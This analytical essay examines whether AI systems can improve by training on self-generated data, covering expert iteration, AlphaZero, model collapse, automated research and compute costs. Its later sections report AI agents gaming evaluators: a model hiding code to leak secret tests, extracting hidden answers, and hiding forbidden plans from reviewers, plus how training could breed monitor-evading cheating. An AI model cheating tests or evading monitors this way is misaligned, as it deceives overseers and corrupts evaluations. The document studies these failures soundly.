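Davidson and colleagues called it an open question how much post-training techniques could achieve in combination. Their examples are mixed. Training a verifier on each step of a solution, instead of only the final answer, was worth about eight times as much training compute on top of the gain from an ordinary verifier. But when DeepMind added six techniques to AlphaCode, its system for programming contests, the share of problems solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, and two of the techniques produced almost all of the improvement. Together the six were worth about six times as much training compute, roughly what a single good technique achieves elsewhere in the review.

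The review also found that many techniques work only on models above a certain size, and that step-by-step prompting usually helps larger models more. A better base model therefore makes later improvements more valuable, and a company that stops doing main runs loses this benefit.

OpenAI may have trained a new base for GPT-5.5 because further training of the old one would have brought little improvement, or because it had more chips. The record computing capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, and a company with more chips has a reason to train a larger model even if the old one could still improve. The rise in Epoch's index doesn't settle the question either, because the leading models of those two years did not all share a base.

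At eight times the old pace, software would double about eight times during a three-month training run. If post-training on a fixed base model had to supply all of this progress, it would need a general gain equivalent to 16 times as much training compute, by Davidson and Houlden's conversion. The advantage of reasoning models, 3.4-fold a year, adds up to about 12-fold over two years, and AI researchers working eight times as fast would do two years of work in those three months. Post-training could then almost keep up until the next model was ready, if its recent gains owed little to new base models or the growing supply of chips. Neither condition is likely to hold completely, so the pace would probably drop during each run.

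## Can an AI system learn from data it made itself?

During a software intelligence explosion, AI would have to produce much of the data that its successors learn from. A model that only copies its own output should learn nothing new. Game-playing programs avoided this problem by spending extra computation on each example, which made the examples better than the programs' ordinary play.

### Expert iteration

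Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called this method expert iteration. They tested it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of stones. The method pairs an "apprentice" with an "expert". The apprentice is a neural network that looks at a position and suggests a move immediately. The expert is a tree search, a slower program that plays out many possible continuations before it chooses. Each round has four steps:

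1. The apprentice plays against itself, which produces a set of positions.
2. The expert analyses each position and records which moves it prefers.
3. The researchers train a new apprentice to predict the expert's choices.
4. The expert uses the new apprentice's suggestions to decide which continuations to explore, so the expert improves too.

The search can improve on the network because it uses the rules of the game, which always determine the winner correctly, even when the network is new and evaluates positions poorly. In the Hex experiments, the search simulated 10,000 games from each position, recorded who won, and spent more of its simulations on the moves that were winning.

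Anthony and his co-authors also tested parts of the cycle separately. A network trained on 400,000 of the search's moves played about as well as the search itself, winning 87 of 162 games without looking any moves ahead. When the search used this network for guidance, it won 97% of its games against the unguided version. Doubling the number of simulations instead gave a win rate of only 56%. On the Elo scale used for chess ratings, those win rates correspond to leads of about 600 and 40 points. The guided search ran at half the speed, but this slowdown was small compared with the gain. After repeated rounds of training without any human games, the full program beat MoHex 1.0, the latest Olympiad-winning Hex program available to the public.

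How much each round adds depends on how much better the expert plays than the apprentice and how much of that gap the next apprentice closes. If searching no longer finds better moves than the network suggests, the cycle stops. Anthony and colleagues also found that the program spent most of its running time making data, because the search was far slower than the network.

### AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero follows the same cycle, as *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains. Silver, Hubert and colleagues trained a separate network for each of three games, starting from random weights, in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). For any position, the network gives a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the final result. A search of 800 simulations uses these predictions to choose each move for both sides. After each game,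 the training algorithm adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the game's result more accurately. AlphaZero updates each network continually instead of training a new one each round.

| | Chess | Shogi (Japanese chess) | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games AlphaZero played against itself | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Search time per move in training | 0.04 seconds | 0.08 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
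| Strong program it overtook | Stockfish, after 4 hours | Elmo, in under 2 hours | AlphaGo Lee, after 8 hours |
| Final match of 100 games | 28 wins, 72 draws against Stockfish | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo | 60 wins, 40 losses against an earlier DeepMind program |

DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to play AlphaZero's training games and 64 to train its networks. The training chips were a newer generation, so the 78-to-1 ratio isn't an exact measure of computing power, but making the data clearly took far more hardware than learning from it. In chess, the 5,000 chips finished about 1,400 games a second. AlphaZero's learned judgement also made its search more selective. It examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million.

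### Learning from checked answers

A language model can attempt a problem many times, and a program can sometimes check the answers. *STaR* (2022) introduced a training method based on this. The model works through many problems step by step. When it gets one wrong, the developers show it the correct answer and ask for reasoning that leads there. They then fine-tune the model on the reasoning that reached correct answers, and repeat the process. The starting model has to do better than chance, and the method did not work with GPT-2 even on arithmetic. On yes-or-no questions, a model often guesses correctly, so bad reasoning enters the training data.

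In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) tried a similar method on Google's PaLM 2 models. A model wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 maths problems. A program discarded those with the wrong final answer, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on up to ten of the remaining solutions per problem. They did the same with 2,342 programming problems, with 64 attempts at each, keeping the programs that passed a set of tests.

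Accuracy on new problems rose by about 6 percentage points in both subjects, with most of the gain coming in the first round. Further rounds added little in maths, and in programming the second round made the model worse. Scores on the training problems kept rising, so Singh and colleagues suspected that the models were fitting too closely to a small set of problems. They also found that a model learned more from its own correct solutions than from human-written ones, even with only one solution per problem. But the method still needed problems written by people and an automatic way to check solutions.

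Simple probability also explains part of the levelling-off. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of 32 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^32.

| Chance of success on one attempt | Chance of at least one success in 32 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 97% |
| 1% | 28% |
| 0.1% | 3% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% |

A model's repeated attempts produce many training examples for problems it can almost solve, and hardly any for problems far beyond it. In the PaLM 2 experiments, the largest gains were on maths problems that the original model solved 25% to 75% of the time.

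Reinforcement learning on verifiable problems, the method behind today's reasoning models, uses the same kind of check but updates the weights continually. Nobody has to write worked solutions. But Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Absolute Zero* that people still choose the questions and supply the answers, and they may not be able to keep up as models improve.

### Models that set their own tasks

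In the Absolute Zero system, a single model writes programming tasks and then solves them. Each task consists of a short program, an input and the output. The model gets two of these and has to work out the third, or it gets several inputs and outputs and has to write the program. The system runs every proposed program to find the correct output, so no person has to provide answers. It rejects programs that crash, use certain risky functions, or give different results when run twice.

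When the model writes a task, its reward is one minus its success rate at solving that task, or zero if it always succeeds or always fails. The reward is therefore highest for tasks that the model can solve only occasionally. The system started from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

With this training, a programming model with 7 billion weights raised its average score on standard maths and coding tests from 40.2 to 50.4. Most of the improvement was in maths, where its score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 even though all the practice tasks were programs. It scored 1.8 points higher on average than the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems. Larger models gained more, with a 3-billion-weight model improving by 5.7 points and a 14-billion-weight model by 13.2. On tests resembling the practice tasks, the smallest model stopped improving after about 200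 training steps, while the larger two kept improving.

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, asked whether this training gives a model new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. They had the 3-billion and 7-billion models attempt each problem many times, before and after training. With few attempts, the trained models did better. With many attempts, the original models did as well or slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. The trained models' answers also became less varied. Chae and colleagues concluded that the original model limits what the training can achieve, because the training can only reinforce solutions that the model already produces.

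This limit is not absolute, because a language model gives some tiny probability to every possible text. A solution is out of reach in practice only when the model would almost never write it. Early in its training, AlphaZero would almost never have played a brilliant sequence of moves either, but its search could find strong moves one at a time. Absolute Zero's solver has no such search and learns only whether its complete answer was right. The PaLM 2 results were also more encouraging. The largest model did better after training than before, however many attempts it had, although the gain was usually largest with a single attempt.

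Other systems set themselves tasks that no computer can check. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes one of them, R-Zero, which treats the most common answer among several attempts as correct. If the model usually makes the same mistake, this method rewards the mistake.

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) uses three models. A "challenger" writes tasks that the "solver" will do badly on, a judge scores the answers, and the solver learns to raise its scores. A fixed judge would eventually no longer be able to tell good answers from better ones, so *J-Zero* keeps training the judge on pairs of answers that can be ranked by how each was made. In some pairs, the solver and the challenger answer the same task, and the judge learns to prefer the solver's answer because the challenger never practises answering. In others, the solver answers a question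 directly and then again in smaller parts, and the judge learns to prefer the second version.

J-Zero improved for at least ten rounds, while R-Zero and another rival system got worse after two. On average, J-Zero scored 4.2 points higher than its rivals on tasks with checkable answers and 8 points higher on tasks without them. Chu and colleagues say the system uses "zero data", but its judge began as a scoring model that other developers had trained. Its challenger and solver began as language models with 4 billion or 8 billion weights, already trained on large amounts of text.

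A system from September 2026 does without even that starting point. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) start two networks, a generator and a learner, from random weights. The generator writes short programs in a very simple programming language. A computer runs them, and the learner practises predicting their output one byte at a time. The researchers reward the generator for programs whose output would push the learner's weights further in the direction they have recently been moving. They first considered rewarding output that was hard to predict, but random noise is the hardest thing to predict and teaches nothing.

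Cowsik and colleagues then tested the learner on text, images, speech, melodies and DNA, none of which had been used to train its weights. Its prediction errors fell steadily as they used more computing power, at a rate comparable to training on real data. Progress was much slower when they used programs drawn at random, without a trained generator. They did, however, use some real text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, and they describe the system as a proof of concept.

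The formula they fitted to the results includes a floor that more computing power cannot lower:

prediction error = E + A × C^(−α)

C is the computing power used, E is the floor, and A and α are constants fitted separately to each kind of data. The learner can pick up general patterns, such as copying and nested structure, but the output of small programs contains no particular facts about the world.

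### Thinking longer to teach a successor

J-Zero's question-splitting comes from iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018. Amplification here means using a model with more computation than usual, for example by having it reason for longer, make many attempts, or divide a hard task among several copies of itself. Distillation means training a successor to give the improved answer directly. The developers then amplify the successor, which should produce even better answers, and train another model on those. Repeating these steps is called iterated distillation and amplification. Expert iteration is a version that uses tree search for amplification.

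Suppose a model needs an hour of reasoning to find a good proof. If its successor learns to find similar proofs in a minute, it can use an hour of reasoning to work on harder problems. This depends on longer thinking producing better answers, because otherwise the successor learns to repeat its predecessor's mistakes faster.

The PaLM 2 experiments give some idea of how much distillation can capture. The largest model solved about 36% of test maths problems with a single answer, and 44% when it wrote 64 answers and chose the most common. After three rounds of training on its checked solutions, its single answers were right 42% of the time, so training had captured most of the original model's gain from voting. With voting, the trained model reached 49%, so amplification could still produce better answers for it to learn from. The overfitting to a small set of problems suggests that such a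 loop also needs new problems.

### Model collapse

Training on self-generated data can also make a model worse, which researchers call model collapse. *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (Zenil, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which models trained on other models' output. Later generations gradually lost the variety of the original data, starting with the rarest material. The early work considered training loops in which synthetic data progressively replaced real data, so nothing outside the loop corrected the errors.

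Rare material can disappear when each model trains on text written by the previous one. Suppose a fact appears in one of every million texts, and each new model trains only on a million texts from its predecessor. Even if every model reproduces the frequencies in its training data exactly, the chance that a sample misses the fact is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%. Once the fact disappears, it can't return, because it is absent from all later training data. The chance that it has disappeared is about 73% after five generations and 84% after ten. Real models also introduce errors.

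If developers keep the original texts in the training data, the facts in those texts remain available to every generation of models. More recent studies that Zenil cites found that developers can limit or avoid collapse if real data keeps accumulating fast enough, and that the outcome depended on the balance of real and synthetic data.

Filtering also changes the result. The PaLM 2 models improved by learning from their own output because a program removed the wrong answers. Each round also started from the original model, which was trained on human text. When the researchers instead continued from the previous round's model, the result did about as well on the practice tasks but considerably worse on a different programming test. Filtering is not complete protection, however. A program that checks only the final answer accepts bad reasoning that happens to reach the right one, and Absolute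 Zero's answers became less varied even though a computer had verified every task.

### A proof that self-improvement must fail

Zenil's paper, from January 2026, argues that model collapse rules out an autonomous intelligence explosion. He represents each round of training as a mixture:

training data = αP + (1 − α)Q

P is the true distribution of data, such as everything people have written, and Q is what the current model produces. A share α of the training data comes from outside the loop. If α stays above some positive level and the model can represent any mixture perfectly, the model moves towards P. With α at 10%, only about 12% of the original error remains after 20 rounds. If α shrinks to zero, Zenil argues, the model loses variety and its average output drifts randomly away from the truth. An AI that improves itself with ever less outside help would meet that condition and collapse.

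The weakest step in Zenil's argument is the link between autonomy and a vanishing α. He counts simulation results, feedback from an environment, and answers validated by an external checker as part of the outside share. By that definition, AlphaZero's training had a constant outside signal, although people provided only the rules. An AI company with no human researchers could also run experiments, whose measured results would come from outside the model. Zenil acknowledges that his proofs don't apply to systems with fixed rules or an independent checker.

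The framework also equates improvement with getting closer to P. A model that reached P would write as people do, while the AI in a software intelligence explosion has to do better than people. Zenil uses the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, to show that training a model on its own output can't give it more information about P. This is true, but a system can improve without new information. The rules of chess already determine which moves are good, and AlphaZero became a far stronger player by working out what they imply.

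Zenil's proof that variety must decline assumes that each model closely fits its sample of training data. A model that generalises from its sample can produce things that the sample doesn't contain. His result on drift depends on another assumption. By his equation, the variance of the drift eventually settles near

σ² ÷ 2α

where σ² is the variance of the random error added in each round. If σ² stays the same while α falls to zero, the drift grows without limit, as he says. But errors from sampling get smaller as the data set grows. If a company keeps the same R human examples and adds more and more synthetic ones, for a total of N, then α is R ÷ N and σ² is proportional to 1 ÷ N. N cancels out, so the drift stays bounded although the human share approaches zero. Errors from other sources, such as the training algorithm, might not shrink in the same way.

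Zenil's paper is more persuasive about how checkers can fail. It argues that no perfect checker exists outside formal domains such as games and code. A checker that is a trained model can collapse along with the model it judges, and if the checker is a simple fixed measure, the model will learn to exploit it. J-Zero is some evidence against the claim about trained checkers, since its judge kept learning inside the loop for ten rounds without collapsing. But that was a short test of small models, and the judge had already learned from outside data.

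Zenil recommends combining neural networks with searches for short programs that could have generated the data. The self-play pretraining system does something similar, but it trains its learner with the ordinary prediction objective, which Zenil considers a cause of collapse. The system got better at predicting real text without training on any. It would not be a closed loop by his definition, because all its data came from a computer running programs by fixed rules.

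### What games supply and research does not

AlphaZero had the exact rules of the game, so its search could calculate exactly what position would follow from any move and simulate a line of play to the end. An AI researcher can't calculate the effects of a new training method this way, and has to train a model to find out.

Every game also ends with a definite result, even between players who move at random, so AlphaZero could learn from its first games. But a beginner at research might try thousands of ideas without finding one that works. Results in AI research are often noisy too, which makes it harder for an AI to tell which of its own examples are worth copying.

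Finally, games take little compute. AlphaZero used less than four seconds of one chip's time to play a game of chess against itself. If each game were instead an experiment that took one chip an hour, the same 5,000 chips would need a year to run 44 million of them. Many experiments in AI research take far more than one chip-hour.

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's comparison with self-driving cars, which developers improved through a cycle similar to AlphaZero's. The process has taken decades, compared with hours for AlphaZero, partly because safety limits how quickly each version can learn on real roads. Sceptics add that simulation can't easily replace the real world here, because an AI that doesn't yet understand messy situations can't generate realistic examples of them.

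Optimists reply that AI research is easier to practise than driving because much of it is code. That is truer of speeding up a program, since each trial can be timed within seconds, than of designing a new kind of network, which may take months of training to test.

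## Can AI check its own research work well enough to learn from it?

AI research resembles a game in that a computer can measure many of its results. It can check whether a program runs, how many hours a training run takes, and whether a model's average prediction error, called its loss, falls. An AI company could therefore have its AI propose thousands of changes to its software, test them automatically, and train the next system on records of the changes that worked.

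This approach works best where checking an answer is much easier than finding it, as when an engineer spends a week finding a faster way to write a program. Davidson adds in the September 2026 Forethought article on data bottlenecks that AI companies have direct access to the work they want to automate. If their AI is weak at some research task, they can study its failures and have it write demonstrations, tests and scoring guides for that task. He also accepts that there is plenty of data on coding but much less on research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing.

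The table lists research tasks from the easiest to check to the hardest.

| Research task | Check | Time for one check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a program faster | Time it and test its output | Seconds to minutes | The tests may miss an error |
| Improve a small model's test scores | Train the model and run the tests | Minutes to hours | A score can rise without a real improvement |
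| Find a better method for a leading model | Train a model at full scale | Weeks to months | A company gets very few checks |
| Choose what to research | Ask experts, or wait for results | Days to years | Experts disagree, and results come late |

### Making programs faster

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so the result doesn't mean real training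 runs could become 52 times as fast.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improves code that engineers have already worked on for years. A user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores each new version. Language models propose changes, the evaluator runs and scores each result, and the best programs go into a database that the system uses to build its next prompts. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system made one matrix multiplication routine in the Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It also found a better way to schedule work in data centres, which recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity.

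Gemini models power AlphaEvolve, so this is a working example of AI making its successors faster to train, but the gain is very small. On Davidson and Houlden's scale, a 1% saving in training equals about 3% of a doubling of software, or less than three days of progress at the recent pace. The two percentages imply that the routine took only about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved about 5%.

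Later results were larger. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system doubled the training speed of one of the largest models at Klarna, a payments company, and improved the model's quality. The system also took two days to find better rules for managing a computer's fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months.

### Raising a fixed score

An experiment takes longer to check because somebody has to train a model first. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten known faults in language models, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and complying with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would choose a method, train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and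 send it to a separate evaluator.

The evaluator scored each model by a geometric mean over three to five tests of the fault, so a method scored zero if even one test showed no improvement. The agents never saw the test questions and did not know that a further test existed. The evaluator also disqualified any model that had become clearly worse at general knowledge, maths or following instructions.

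For each of the ten faults, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden test. Chen and colleagues also tried selected methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains held. The rules barred the agents from copying a stronger model's answers, and 74% of the methods used text that the small model had written itself. An AI can therefore use a measured score to make useful training data from a model's own output. However, methods tuned on a single test did not generalise.

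Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. They proposed ideas for seven of the faults, and on all seven the best AI method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, and it favours the agents, which could test and revise their ideas while the humans could not. The winning AI method was also the best of about 150, and scores are noisy. If all 150 had been equally good, luck would have put the top score about 2.6 standard deviations above its true value.

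In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 data sets in about 60 hours. The best one, with about 2,400 examples, raised the model's score in an automated safety audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full safety training. This is close to what the loop requires, since an AI made data that improved a stronger one. But the early version had already received some safety training, and the audit covered only the ten faults.

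Anthropic describes an earlier project in which AI agents tried to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 combined hours, for about $18,000. Humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

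### Research without a score

Agents built on the same Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse when they had no score to raise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how the personas of language models are structured and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a table-reading model has changed in character. For each question, an agent had to write a conference paper in six days, with $3,000 of model use and further credits for GPUs.

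The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments. They did all the engineering, except that the researchers had to fix a bug in the surrounding software. The original authors graded the two papers on a scale of 1 to 6, and gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

Both authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents went wrong when a hypothesis did badly in a quick test. In the persona project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other project, the agent abandoned six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then argued that no solution existed. The agents based these decisions on tests that used small, artificial or hand-picked data. David Africa, one of the original authors, wrote that the agent's hypotheses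 "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Two papers are a small sample, the graders knew an AI had written them, and some of the leading researchers were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Kirgis and colleagues disclose this, and when they repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in much the same way. The agents in the two studies also used different supporting software, so the missing score may not explain the whole difference in results.

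AI reviewers are the closest thing to an automatic check on this kind of work. The agents' own reviewer assessed their drafts over about 15 rounds of revision and never recommended acceptance. It listed many of the faults that the human authors later raised, but mixed them with minor complaints, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable reviewer could drive fast progress through reinforcement learning. They can't tell whether theirs was reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts. That kind of reviewer would be useless for training, since every attempt would receive the same reward.

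Human reviewers are also an unreliable standard. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. An AI trained to get papers accepted would therefore learn from decisions that depend partly on chance.

Anthropic's comparison of research decisions is more encouraging, but its design limits what it can show. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated Claude Mythos Preview's choice better than the researcher's 64% of the time. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge could see what had followed from the researcher's choice but had to estimate what would have followed from the model's.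 In 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

### How a poor checker spoils the data

If a company trains on the work that a checker approves, the checker's mistakes become part of the training data. Suppose a checker approves every good solution and wrongly approves 2% of the bad ones. If p is the share of attempts that are good, then

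bad share of approved data = 0.02(1 − p) ÷ (p + 0.02(1 − p))

| Good attempts (p) | Bad share of approved data |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 15% |
| 1% | 66% |
| 0.1% | 95% |

A checker that works well on easy tasks can therefore approve mostly bad examples on the hardest ones, where an AI has the most to learn. Training on the approved examples then makes undetected errors more common. With p at 10%, fewer than 2% of all attempts are bad but pass the check. If the next model imitates the approved data exactly, 15% of its attempts will be bad ones that pass, because the checker removed only the failures it caught.

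Some of these errors are accidents, and others exploit the checker. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, found that the system's programs sometimes raised their scores by returning an unexpected data type that tricked the evaluator.

METR (2026) met the same problem in June when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. On some tasks GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, which METR defines to include exploiting bugs in the test and using methods the task forbids. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

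| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The estimate varies more than twentyfold depending on the scoring rule, and a company that trained on the same attempts would also have to choose which ones to reward. METR tested a finished model, so its results don't show how much cheating got into anyone's training data.

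In the study of the ten faults, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance. In ten, it built training data that imitated the format of a test, and in eight it tried to hide a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some attempts fell into more than one group. Only one cheating attempt, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard.

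Much of this success came from heavy supervision. One AI monitor read every program before the agent could run it, another compared the program with the agent's written description, and a third searched the agent's reasoning afterwards. Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more determined to cheat might tamper with the scoring itself.

Repeated training could produce an agent that cheats without being caught. If a company removes the cheating that its monitors catch and trains on everything else, any cheating left in the data is the kind the monitors miss, and training reinforces it. METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved and from OpenAI's policy of not training against the model's written reasoning, since such training would encourage the model to hide its intentions. METR might worry more if future models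 seemed much better behaved, because they could have learned to evade the monitors.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) extends this worry to research that has no clear score. It argues that automated work on AI safety could look convincing and still contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. A company would then be confident in a wrong result. In the loop, it would also pass the error on to the next system as an example of good research.

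AI reviewers miss many bugs even in ordinary code. Anthropic found that its automatic reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. These were hard cases, since Anthropic's engineers had already missed them.

### Checks that need a training run

Chen and colleagues' agents could try about 150 methods for each fault because a check took half an hour on one chip. In three months, a company could run more than 4,000 such checks one after another, or finish one main training run. The difference in computing power is much greater, as the chip-hours that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4 would be enough for nearly 500 million half-hour checks.

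Even checking programs can use more computing power than writing them. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), the evaluator is often the bottleneck in AlphaEvolve, and a later version allowed up to 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes) to check each program.

Noise increases the compute needed to check an experiment, because two runs of the same training program give slightly different results. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal signals. The evaluator trained each design several times from different random starting points to keep random variation from misleading the search.

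Detecting small improvements takes many more repeated runs. Suppose a new method raises a model's score by 1%, while the scores of individual runs vary by 2%. To make the gain twice as large as the statistical uncertainty, a company would need about 32 runs of the old method and 32 of the new. A gain half as large would need four times as many. A company can afford that many runs when each takes half an hour, but not when each trains a leading model, so it has to rely on small models to find most of its improvements.

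These studies add to the mixed evidence on whether findings from small models hold for large ones. The methods for fixing faults worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, but the agents' result on weak supervision didn't carry over cleanly to a much larger model. Chen and colleagues also expect some faults to appear only when an AI works on a task for days. Finding and fixing those would take many long runs, so research on them could fall behind research on capabilities that are quicker to measure.

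### Goals and research taste

In all of the scored tasks, people chose the goal and wrote the scoring method. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user of AlphaEvolve typically provides the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* found that even users with a clear mathematical aim were often unsure how to define the problem. If AI wrote the evaluators, something would have to check them too.

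Anthropic doubts that this matters much for the pace of progress. It argues that most advances in AI are incremental, with researchers making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and that Claude is already good at that kind of work. The 2026 experiment with human guidance gives this view some support. Chen and colleagues started 30 searches from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose the direction in 30 others. Both groups did about equally well, so choosing a direction mattered little once people had settled on good tests. Kirgis and colleagues also say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies depends on open-ended research.

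If people kept setting research directions, they would eventually limit the speed of the whole process. Anthropic puts that job at a single-digit percentage of the work. If it were 5% and AI did everything else instantly, research would go at most 20 times as fast. The models of a software intelligence explosion, however, start from full automation, in which AI sets directions as well.

Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, doubts that companies can supply the data to teach this. He told Transformer that much of what AI researchers know is in their heads, and that some of it depends on studies nobody has done yet. Davidson's proposal that AI write its own tests and scoring guides would help where somebody can say what a good answer looks like. A scoring guide for research taste would be only as good as its writer's judgement until experiments showed whether the favoured ideas worked.

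There is also little evidence that an AI becomes a better researcher by training on its own research. AlphaEvolve, as Google DeepMind describes it, puts its best programs into later prompts, and the agents that fixed faults kept notes between attempts. Neither process changes the weights of the AI doing the research. Claude's speedup on the speed task rose from 3 to 52 times over several generations of models, but Anthropic does not say how much of that gain came from training on checked research work.

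The agents' records would make a small training set. Chen and colleagues collected 1,601 methods, but these were aimed at only ten faults. Google's PaLM 2 models seemed to overfit even with thousands of maths problems to practise on. A company could collect many more records, but it would need a wide range of research problems with trustworthy scores.

Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict whether a method will work before anyone tries it, so that researchers can save expensive experiments for the most promising ideas. This would make part of research taste checkable. Each check would still require an experiment, and for methods whose value shows only at full scale, that experiment is a main training run.

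## How much computing power does making data use up?

After full automation, an AI company would need chips to run its AI researchers, run their experiments, make training data and train the next system. The growth equation includes only the first two uses, and Davidson's spreadsheets in Forethought's March 2025 note on retraining divide the chips between research and training. Neither includes chips for making data. If the stock of chips is fixed, the company can make data only by taking chips from the other three uses.

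### Four uses for the same chips

Companies already spend heavily on the first use. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the median researcher there used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at public prices in October 2026, 62% more than in September. The figure was $23,000 at the 90th percentile.

A company can run its agents as a few fast copies or as many slow ones. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, estimates that 1,000 specialised chips of a kind expected by 2027 could run a model with 10 trillion weights as 1,000 copies writing 1,350 tokens a second each, or as 440,000 copies writing 45 each. The slow copies produce about 15 times as many tokens in total. AI researchers working on an urgent project need the fast setting, but data generation can mostly use the slow one, because nobody is waiting for any particular example.

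Experiments, the second use, often involve training models to test an idea. Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that experiments waste a lot of chip time because of failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs.

In the third use, making data, a model writes tasks or solutions, and the company runs programs or other models to check them. In the fourth, training the successor, the company adjusts the successor's weights so that it learns from this data. The two overlap in reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own attempts during training. Denain and Wu count all of post-training as part of the training run, so a company could spend a lot of computing power on self-generated data and have all of it counted as training.

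Some data costs almost nothing extra, such as the records of the AI researchers' own successful projects.

### Why longer thinking makes data expensive

Writing a token takes one pass through the network. Learning from it takes about three times as much calculation, because the training algorithm also has to work out how each weight should change. But chips do less useful work per second when a model is writing. Dean assumes that they reach about 30% of their top speed in general and 10% when running models for customers. The two effects roughly cancel, so a model takes about as much chip time to write a token as to learn from one.

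To make examples better than its ordinary output, however, the model has to reason for longer or try many times. If each attempt takes T tokens and a share p of attempts passes the check, then

tokens written per accepted example = T ÷ p

Suppose an attempt takes 10,000 tokens and one in ten succeeds. The model then writes 100,000 tokens for each accepted solution, so making the data takes about ten times as much chip time as learning from it. To help the successor reach the answer quickly, the company might train it on a version condensed to 1,000 tokens, which would raise the ratio to about 100. DeepMind's ratio for AlphaZero was similar.

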